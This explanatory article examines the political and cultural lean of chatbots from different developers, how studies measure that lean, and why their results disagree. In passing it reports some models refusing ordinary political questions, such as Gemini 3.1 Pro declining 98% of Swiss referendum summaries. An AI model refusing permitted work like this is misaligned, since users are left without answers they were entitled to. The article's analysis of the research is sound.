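# Political and cultural values in chatbots from different developers

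## Where a chatbot's political answers come from, and what comparing developers can show

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer political questions differently depending on which company made them. In 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots questions including whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the US economy, according to The Decoder's report *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers overall, so its reply probably reflects a general habit of balance, which the other five lack, more than any view about conquest.

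Two influences could explain such differences. The first is inherited lean, a political tendency that the developer didn't ask for but that the chatbot's language model can pick up from its training text, most of which comes from the web. The second is developer intent, which is what the company has said or documented that it wants the model's political behaviour to be. This definition excludes guesses about what executives privately believe, so some developers have no known intent on a given topic.

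### Five places where an answer takes shape

A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some companies publish theirs, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The copy includes whatever training put into the weights, but not the company's surrounding software.

| Place | Who controls it | How quickly it can change | Does it travel with a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
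| Pretraining data | The developer, within what the web and its suppliers offer | Weeks to months | Yes, in the weights |
| Post-training | The developer, through example answers, raters and their guidelines | Days to weeks | Yes, in the weights |
| System prompt | The developer, companies that build on the model, and to a lesser degree users | Minutes | No; whoever runs the copy writes a new one |
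| Web search | The developer chooses the search tool; publishers write the pages | Constantly, even if the developer does nothing | No |
| Filters outside the model | Whoever runs the service | Minutes to days | No |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. Developers choose which texts the model sees and how often. OpenAI showed its early model GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets because it thought Wikipedia was of higher quality, according to Snoswell's *How do you stop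 an AI model from turning Nazi?* A company that dislikes the politics of a finished base model can change the mix of texts, but it then has to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of the work.

Some evidence suggests that a political lean enters at this stage. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined three open models whose training data do not overlap. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and most of the base models already expressed stances like those in their data. This is a correlation across eight policy issues. The researchers did not retrain a model on a different mix of data to see whether its stances changed.

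Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on example answers, then on ratings that people or other AI systems give to competing answers. A company can state political preferences explicitly in its annotation guidelines, the written instructions for the people who write or rate those answers. Snoswell cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI instructed its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Post-training is also quick, taking about nine days for Olmo 3. Training on example answers took roughly two of those days, including a comparison of four training settings.

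Training on example answers may matter more for a model's politics than the rest of post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on either of two public collections of example answers. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks for teaching a model to follow instructions. With WildChat, the average probability that a small Llama 3 model took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, that probability barely changed, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. Later training on a standard set of ratings changed little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built ratings data with a deliberate gap in values between the preferred and rejected answers, training on it did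 change the model's stances.

A company can change its model's politics by accident when it picks a post-training dataset for some other reason. WildChat and Alpaca, for example, are not meant to teach a view on immigration. A political shift during post-training is therefore not evidence of developer intent by itself.

The system prompt is text that the developer puts before every conversation to steer the model without retraining it. According to *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), the model's developer sets the highest-ranking rules, a company building a product on the model can add its own, and users can store preferences that rank lowest. Most developers keep their prompts confidential, but xAI publishes Grok's and, by Snoswell's account, was editing it daily in July 2025. Prompts can change the tone of political answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When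 Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reported that many models will take a more neutral stance when prompted, one that more users trust. It is unclear how dependable this effect is. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve, so a published prompt is good evidence of what a company wanted but weaker evidence of what the model does.

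Many chatbots also search the web when asked a question and add the pages they find to the model's input, so their answers depend partly on which outlets the search tool ranks highly. There is little evidence about this influence. The evaluation firm Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Because that figure combines three faults, it doesn't show how many of the failures began with the choice of sources.

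Filters are separate programs that inspect the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Users who get no answer usually cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the exchange, and researchers have the same difficulty. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted blocks from the platform that serves Alibaba's Qwen models as refusals. They also note that a restriction in the serving software applies only to the provider's own service, while one in the weights is present in every copy and every modified version.

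### Developers as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, circumstances determine which cases receive a treatment, whereas in a planned experiment the researcher decides. The researcher looks for groups that differ in one respect and are otherwise alike. The textbook case comes from the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies piped water to houses in the same streets, one from a sewage-laden stretch of the Thames and the other from further upstream, so neighbours differed little apart from their water. The physician John Snow compared the deaths among the two companies' customers.

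Many chatbot developers train their models on much of the same web text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models released from 2019 to 2023. Developers had used filtered copies of the archive to train at least 64% of them. More recently, PPC Land summarised an investigation by The Atlantic that listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the developers using the archive. Developers' stated aims differ widely. Elon Musk promotes Grok as "truth-seeking" and an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Gab, a right-wing social network, describes its model Arya as built on Christian values and conservative principles. A European consortium designed its model Teuken to reflect European values. If models trained on much the same text answer differently, their developers' choices are a plausible cause. The shared text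 is a plausible cause if the models answer alike despite their developers' opposed aims.

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of six languages each model supported, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. Among American models, Gemini described figures associated with progressive causes more favourably, and Grok did the same for figures associated with national sovereignty. The researchers did not try to identify what caused such differences, because most companies disclose too little about how they design their models. The study therefore does not establish the title's claim that models reflect their creators' ideology.

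The obstacle is confounding, which means that some other difference between the groups could have produced the same result. Snow's two companies differed in their water, but two AI companies may differ in data, raters, guidelines, prompts, search tools and filters, and sometimes in law as well, since China restricts the political content of AI services. A difference between their chatbots' answers could come from any combination of these. Comparing companies that share one element can at least rule that element out as a full explanation. Buyl and colleagues found clear differences between Alibaba's and Baidu's models, which operate under the same Chinese rules, so the rules cannot fully explain either company's results.

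Outsiders also cannot check how much training text the developers have in common. A California law now requires summaries of training data, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that those from OpenAI and Anthropic name no specific datasets. xAI sued over the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Models from different companies can also influence one another through their training data. Asked in court whether xAI had "distilled" OpenAI's technology, meaning trained a model on another model's outputs, Musk said that AI companies generally do this to each other and that xAI had "partly" done so, TechRound reported. Text written by chatbots also ends up on the web, where developers collect training data. In a July 2026 sample of web pages, the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of those that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. Both routes would tend to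 make models more alike whether or not their developers wanted this, so a similarity between Grok and ChatGPT might come from shared web data or from training Grok on ChatGPT's outputs.

### Designs that separate the causes

Comparing a model with itself, before and after a known change, removes most of these confounders. Bladon and Bent did this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), testing seven families of small models before and after post-training. In each forced-choice question, the model had to pick which of two countries in a described incident had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China. After Alibaba's post-training, the odds in China's favour were about 18 to 1. Six of the seven families moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, though coin flips would produce a split at least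 that lopsided one time in eight.

This result can be true even though Ceron and colleagues found political stances in most base models. Their study concerns policies such as welfare and migration, whereas Bladon and Bent's concerns rivalry between states. Bladon and Bent also allow that a base model may have leanings that their test doesn't reveal.

Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence of what caused a change when only time separates the two measurements. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes how the adjectives that models attached to the candidates shifted during the 2024 US presidential campaign. "Charismatic" moved mostly towards Kamala Harris and "trustworthy" towards Donald Trump. The researchers did not attribute the shift to Harris's nomination alone, because too many other things could have caused it.

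A within-model experiment gives tighter control because it changes one thing while the model stays the same. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful political activity and varied only the city names and the word for the government. One version mentioned Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and another the invented Kingsport and Fairhaven. Chinese-developed models refused the Chinese version substantially more often. General caution cannot explain the difference, because a model that was only being cautious would treat all three versions alike. Running Grok with and without one sentence of its system prompt is the same type of experiment, as is training one base model on either WildChat or Alpaca. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping city names shows what a model responds to, but not whether the response came from pretraining, post-training or a filter.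 Only an experiment that changes one of those directly can determine the source.

Outsiders often cannot alter the models because they belong to companies that disclose little. A difference in differences can then remove part of the confounding. Suppose developer B has announced that it wants more conservative answers on certain topics, and developer A has announced nothing. A researcher measures how often each chatbot gives an answer with only left-leaning arguments. The figures below are invented.

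| Invented example | Topics B has spoken about | Other political topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Developer B | 25% | 40% | −15 points |

On the topics B has spoken about, its chatbot is 35 points less likely than A's to give a one-sided left answer. Not all 35 points should be credited to the announced aim, because B's chatbot is also 10 points lower on other topics, where B announced nothing. That smaller gap presumably reflects different data or a different house style. Subtracting it from the 35 leaves 25 points. Working along the rows gives the same result: (25 − 40) − (60 − 50) = −25.

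The calculation assumes that without B's policy, the gap between the developers would have been the same on both kinds of topic, which can't be confirmed from any table. If B had trained on a social network whose users argue mostly about the topics in the first column, the assumption would be false, and the 25 points would include the effect of the training data as well as that of the policy.

Liu and colleagues compared four American and four Chinese models on political requests and on non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. However, about 17 of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, changed the estimate to −0.9 points. Asking each model more questions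 would not solve this problem, because the comparison includes too few developers.

With so few companies to compare, the most informative cases are those in which a developer has documented an aim that runs against the lean of its data. Evidence from these cases can show whether the aim or the data prevails, on which topics, and through which of the five places. If the aim matched the lean of the data, the answers would look much the same whether or not the developer had intervened.

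## How political lean is measured, and why tests disagree

Researchers need to measure a chatbot's politics before they can tell whether its developer's aim overcame the political lean of its training data. Some tests make the model choose from fixed options, and others score text it writes freely. Different tests can rank the same companies in nearly opposite orders, so a claim about a chatbot's politics depends a good deal on the test used.

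### Quizzes and voting questionnaires

The best-known quiz is the Political Compass, a website that presents 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Users choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), a weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian. Each runs from −10 to +10. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site does not publish its formula, so outsiders can't check how much each answer counts.

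Voting advice questionnaires use the positions of real parties instead. Before each major election, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes the Wahl-O-Mat. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on a series of statements, and see how closely they match each party. The 2025 version had 38 statements, including one that Germany should continue to support Ukraine with military aid. Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave these statements to three models and calculated the share on which each model gave the same answer as each party. When tested in German, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the Greens on 84% of the statements, the Social Democrats on 76%, the Christian Democrats on 45% and the right-wing populist AfD on 26%. The top two parties were only three statements apart, so this is better evidence of a general lean to the left than of a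 specific lean toward the Greens.

Chatbots often hedge on such questions, so many researchers force them to choose. *Large Means Left* (2025), another Wahl-O-Mat study, required chatbots to answer "Yes", "Neutral" or "No", and its prompt added "Never explain yourself!" Other tests offer two rivals, like the pairs of countries that Bladon and Bent used. Forced answers are easy to count, and they can reveal a preference in the model's weights that hedging would normally hide. Because of that hedging, ordinary users may rarely encounter the preference.

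### Judging what a model writes

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) was an early attempt to combine several instruments. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published it that January.

Rozado's first method compares a model's wording with politicians' speech. It uses 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress say far more often than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 with the opposite pattern, such as "illegal immigrants". Rozado had each model write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then calculated:

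score = D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of phrase frequencies differ and is zero if they are identical. A negative score means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'. Every conversational model scored below zero. The method also seems to work on news outlets. Across 48 of them, the use of these phrases had a correlation of 0.80 with media bias ratings from the company AllSides.

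A score of zero may not mean neutral. Rozado included two models trained to be partisan. LeftwingGPT used many more Democratic phrases, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases like "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones like "balanced budget". If so, a writer with no political lean would score as mildly Democratic.

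For the second and third methods, an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the free text. It labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and scored the sentiment towards 290 public figures as −1, 0 or +1. The fourth method was a set of three political quizzes, which each model took ten times. Conversational models came out left of centre on all four methods. Base models leaned mildly left on the first three but scored near the centre on the quizzes, perhaps because they often answer incoherently.

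To combine the methods, Rozado converted each result into a distance from the average of the models tested, in standard deviations, and averaged these distances for each model. This is a reasonable way to rank models, but it can't show how far any of them is from neutral, because zero on this scale is the average model.

AI raters make it easy to code thousands of answers, but their ratings need checking. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had models write a short essay on each Political Compass proposition and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge how strongly the essay agreed with it. The rater matched the researchers' judgment of whether an essay agreed or disagreed in 90% of 248 cases. Rating the politics of news articles seems to be harder. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.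 The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked ordinary Americans to rate chatbots' answers for political bias. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents compared pairs of anonymised answers. They said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction, Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and respondents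 judged its answer to be slanted to the left.

Harrison reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI's models, at four times that of Google's, and second strongest for xAI's. On average, respondents' ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

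Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average slant of −0.02, where negative means towards the Democrats. Respondents perceived no slant on 21 of 30 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three, so the near-zero average mostly reflects topics with no perceived slant, rather than left and right slants that cancel out. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, with a perceived left slant on 27 topics and none on the other three.

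These ratings measure how Americans perceive answers, so a factually correct answer can count as slanted. Hall acknowledges this problem, which should be limited because the questions are mostly about values. The main advantage of the ratings is that people of both parties judge the kind of text that users read.

Hall described a second run, covering models released by late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. The results for three developers show how little the rankings agree:

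| Developer | Rozado's combined ranking of 20 models | Perceived slant, first run | Perceived slant, late summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash furthest left; the small Gemma 1.1 2b least left | Least slanted | Gemini the only major model near neutral |
| xAI | Grok Beta second least left | Second most left | Grok most left |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o fourth furthest left | Most left | Noticeably left |

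The results may differ because the tests differ or because the models do. Rozado tested Gemini 1.5, while the American respondents rated Gemini 2.5, and Google may have changed the models' political lean in between. The only way to separate the two explanations is to give the same models different tests.

### The same models on two Swiss tests

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, did this with two Swiss instruments. The abstract one was Smartvote, a voting advice questionnaire with 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The possible answers are yes (100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0). Most members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, had filled it in before the 2023 election. Barmettler left out eight questions on budgets and compared the answers of 66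 models with those of 184 elected members from six parties:

agreement = 100 × (1 − mean of (model's answer − member's answer)² / 100²)

A model that answers "yes" where a member answered "rather yes" scores 93.75 on that question. If the member answered "no", it scores 0.

Barmettler tested nine leading models on 48 Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Swiss citizens receive an official booklet before each vote. Barmettler gave the models the booklet's summary, told them to answer only yes or no, and compared their answers with the parties' voting recommendations. Adding background and the arguments of both sides in further runs changed few answers. The government publishes the booklets in all four national languages, German, French, Italian and Romansh, so Barmettler could repeat the test in each. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 98% of the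 votes, while Mistral Large did so on only 50%.

The main comparison uses the short German texts and covers eight models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these texts. On Smartvote, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums. The correlation between how far right a party stands and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, and it rose for all eight models (p = 0.008). A model's position on one test did not predict its position on the other, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

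Some of this comes from reducing the possible answers from four to two, which lowers agreement with every party but would not by itself change which party a model agrees with most. Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models are cautious about change. Grok 4.20 answered yes to 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large to 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative answer. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will agree with them less. But the other six models answered yes about half the time, so rejecting most proposals does not explain their shift.

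Memory may have played a part, since GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of voters in 97.9% of the referendums and its training text probably includes news of the results. Remembering the results could lead a model to match centrist parties, because they tend to be on the winning side in Switzerland, although Barmettler argues that remembered results would not determine which party a model matches. Agreement with voters did not fall significantly on referendums held after a model's release, whose results it could not have learned in training. This is somewhat reassuring, but two of the models had only eight such votes.

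Barmettler also placed Chinese and Western models in one political space, built from the two dimensions on which the parliamentarians' Smartvote answers differed most. All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's average, and their country of origin made no detectable difference (p = 0.872). Barmettler presents this as a test of Buyl and colleagues' claim that models reflect their creators' ideology. The two findings are compatible, because Buyl and colleagues asked about political figures, while Smartvote covers Swiss domestic policy, which has little to do with the subjects that China restricts. Barmettler also argues that the convergence counts against pretraining data as the cause. This seems doubtful, because the models would probably also converge if Chinese and Western developers trained them on much of the same web text.

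### The case against forced quizzes

Both Swiss tests demand a one-word answer, a practice that Röttger and colleagues criticised in 2024. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass to language models, 10 of which forced the model to choose an option. Without an instruction to choose, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option, and even the most compliant of the ten models in their study failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. Of 100 unusable answers they read, 63% presented arguments for both sides and only 6% were refusals. They argued that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that choice is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

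They also showed that trivial changes in wording can change a model's answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten phrasings, its position on the Compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

The model nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten phrasings, as did the other model in that experiment. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on exact coordinates than on the general direction, and some later work supports this. Barmettler cites a finding by Sakhawat and colleagues that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%. Comparisons between models could then be reliable even if individual scores are not. In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay-based test, which involved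 no forced choice, most models still came out economically left and socially liberal.

Other results cast even more doubt on the quizzes. Kamal and colleagues further trained four small models on eight datasets, four political and four not. The non-political datasets shifted Compass scores about as often as the political ones. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested eight open models in 14 languages, concludes that a single run of the quiz is unreliable. The economic score is especially noisy because it is based on only 18 questions.

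### Choices that move the score

Researchers treat refusals differently. Barmettler replaced missing Smartvote answers with the midpoint of the scale and excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. Of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the most. It was also the model that most often gave both sides in the Washington Post's test, so excluding models that refuse often may remove the most even-handed ones from a study of bias. Kurtulus and Kruspe counted a refusal as a mismatch with every party, which made Grok look less aligned with all of them.

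Dropping refusals from the score can be even more misleading. When given the short Romansh texts, Mistral Large refused to answer on 42% of the referendums and answered yes on 82% of the rest. Counting the refusals as no would cut its yes rate to about 48%. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* avoids the problem by treating an unjustified refusal as a separate type of bias.

Some models favour an option for its place in the list, so the order of the options can matter as much as the wording of the question. Shuffling the options would reveal this bias. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that models' answers to political surveys can become statistically random once the bias is corrected. Reversing the statements helps to detect a related tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes. Röttger and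 colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist on negated versions of the Compass propositions.

A word limit can turn a balanced answer into a one-sided one. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated a Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. The newspaper had found that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, and the replication found a similar share. Without the word limit the share fell to 62%, and without any of the newspaper's instructions it fell to 34%. The post then removed questions, including one about conquering new territory, on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. On the remaining questions, 15.8% of answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

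Because that last step removed some questions, it does not show that GPT-5.5 is balanced on them. An answer that presents both sides can also still lean one way. The AI raters judged that, overall, 67.4% of the answers to the remaining questions leaned at least somewhat left, most of them moderately.

Many studies query models through an API, the interface for programmers, while most of the public uses an app. The app adds the developer's system prompt, and often web search and the user's stored preferences. Researchers using the API usually write their own prompt, and many set the model's randomness to zero. API results are therefore better evidence about the model's weights, while app results are better evidence about what users see. The API and the app may also run different models. The "ChatGPT" in Kurtulus and Kruspe's December 2025 paper was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the app had replaced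 with newer models long before.

Each of these scores also depends on where the centre is placed. Barmettler's centre is the average of the Swiss parliamentarians in the sample, 58 of whom belong to the Swiss People's Party. If that party had won more seats, the centre would have moved right, and every model would have appeared further left with the same answers. American studies usually place the centre between Democrats and Republicans. A model that supports universal public health insurance looks left-wing on that scale, although conservatives in many other countries also support it. Rozado warns that results from a mostly American standpoint may not apply elsewhere.

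### Checks for a headline

Suppose a headline announces that an update has moved a chatbot to the right. Before believing it, a reader should check a few things:

- Whether the researchers gave the same test to the old and new versions, both through the app or both through the API. A report that names only the brand is not enough.
- What the full prompt was, including any word limit or demand for a single answer.
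- How often each version refused or hedged. If the new one refuses more, the score may have moved because different questions now count.
- Whether the shift is larger than the variation from rewording the questions and reordering the options.
- Whether the questions divide actual voters, and which country's centre the score assumes.
- Who or what rated the answers, and whether people from more than one party checked a sample.
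- Whether a second type of test shows the same shift. If a quiz score moves and ordinary readers notice no difference, the update may have changed how the model takes quizzes and little else.

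## How alike the assistants of different developers are

Most chatbots lean the same way on American political questions, whichever company made them, though they differ widely in how often they take a side. But studies have found that their answers about governments and political figures differ according to the developer's country.

### The Washington Post's six chatbots

In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 questions to one model from each of six developers. The questions cover disputes such as the death penalty, health insurance and trans rights, and come from a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which Americans rated chatbots' answers. The newspaper queried the models through their APIs, without personalisation and with a 30-word limit on each answer, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. A reporter then sorted the answers by whether they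 contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The last two columns below are derived from the newspaper's shares of answers in each category.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Left minus right | Takes one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% | +77 | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | +63 | 77% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% | +47 | 53% |
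| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% | +43 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% | +7 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% | +7 | 7% |

Grok and Gemini have the same net score, although they behave very differently. Grok gave 12 answers with only left-leaning arguments and 10 with only right-leaning ones, which nearly cancel out. Gemini gave 2 answers with only left-leaning arguments and presented both sides in the other 28. The two are equally balanced by net score, but 73% of Grok's answers were one-sided, compared with 7% of Gemini's.

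With so few questions, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. If the reporter had classified one of Grok's left-only answers as right-only, Grok would have had 11 of each and a net score of zero. Changing one right-only answer to left-only would have given it 13 left-only and 9 right-only answers, for a net score of 13. Claude gave only one more left-only answer than Grok.

The uncertainty is even greater if the 30 questions are treated as a sample of all the political questions people might ask. A 95% confidence interval for Grok's left-only share then runs from about 25% to 58%, which includes the shares of Claude and Arya. The intervals for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek also overlap, so the test can't establish which of the two is further left. Two differences are too large to dismiss as sampling error. Gemini gave both sides far more often than any other model, and Grok gave 10 right-only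 answers, while no other model gave more than 2.

A discrepancy in the figures also makes Arya's result a little uncertain. The Decoder reports that Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one, but the shares in the table imply a ratio of 15 to 1. Either way, Arya leaned left, despite Gab's stated aim of building a conservative model.

The 30-word limit probably raised the share of one-sided answers for most of these models, as the LessWrong replication found for GPT-5.5. Nobody has shown that it raised every model's share equally, so some of the gap between Gemini and the rest could reflect how well each model fits two arguments within the limit.

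The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave answers closer to OpenAI's than Anthropic's model did. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup polls that The Decoder cites. DeepSeek didn't stand out from the American models, which suggests that a developer's nationality doesn't strongly shape answers about American domestic policy.

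Google's and OpenAI's models were also at the two extremes of the American ratings that the Polarization Research Lab reported in 2025. The two results are not fully independent, since the newspaper reused the lab's questions. But the newspaper tested newer models and judged them differently, so the contrast between Google and OpenAI does not seem to depend on one method or model version.

In Forum AI's May 2026 study of news questions, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

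In the Washington Post's test, 12 of Grok's one-sided answers leaned left and 10 leaned right. This contradicts Forum AI's finding less than it seems to, because the counts are close and because Forum AI asked about news, including foreign affairs, while the newspaper asked mostly about policy. Forum AI's finding for Gemini also fits the table. Both of Gemini's one-sided answers leaned left, so a study of only the direction of biased answers would group Gemini with ChatGPT, no matter how rarely Gemini gives such answers.

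### The claim that models converge

Some researchers think language models have similar left-liberal defaults whoever makes them. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. More recently, Sakhawat and colleagues found that 96.3% of the models they tested fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, which Barmettler cites as evidence of convergence. But a quarter of the Compass is a large area, so two models within it can still disagree about a lot.

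Barmettler also found that the leading models of 19 families from rival companies agreed with each other more on the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire (92.3% on average) than politicians from the same Swiss party did (88.6%).

Part of that closeness may come from the scoring. Barmettler's formula squares the distance between two answers, so the gap between "rather yes" and "rather no" counts only a quarter as much as the gap between "yes" and "no". Models that choose the milder options more often than politicians do would therefore appear to agree even where they take opposite sides. Barmettler also fills in missing answers with the midpoint, which would have a similar effect.

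One study extends the finding to Danish politics. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and two colleagues asked models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Alibaba for their positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, a type of voting advice questionnaire. All the models came out at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*.

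Brandl's team then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never ranked the right-wing Conservatives, Venstre or Denmark Democrats first. The recommendations did not simply follow the models' own position, which was near the Social Democrats.

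Dutch results support the same conclusion. The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots before a national election, and in over half of the tests they suggested either Geert Wilders' far-right Freedom Party or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*. They rarely mentioned the centre-right CDA. Before Japan's February 2026 election, researchers asked chatbots for voting advice and concluded that the recommendations depended on which sources the models could access, according to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC. A model's answers to a policy questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to which party it will recommend.

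### Whether size, openness or region predicts a model's position

If models do converge, then facts about who made them and how should tell us little about their politics. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tested this with 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024 by developers in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. They used questions from American opinion surveys and asked each one ten times. On the most divisive topics, which included abortion, immigration and the presidential election, they coded each answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral, and calculated:

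D = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers

score = D × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

H is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each of the three types. It is zero if a model always gives the same type of answer and log₂ 3, about 1.58, if it gives all three equally often. A model that always sides with the Democrats therefore scores 1, and less consistent answers bring the score closer to zero.

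A model scores zero if it is always neutral or if it sides with each party half the time, so a score near zero can mean either neutrality or inconsistency, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula would not distinguish the two chatbots that tied in the Washington Post's test. It gives about 0.05 for Gemini and 0.001 for Grok when applied to the newspaper's figures, which makes Grok look slightly more neutral than Gemini, even though Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time.

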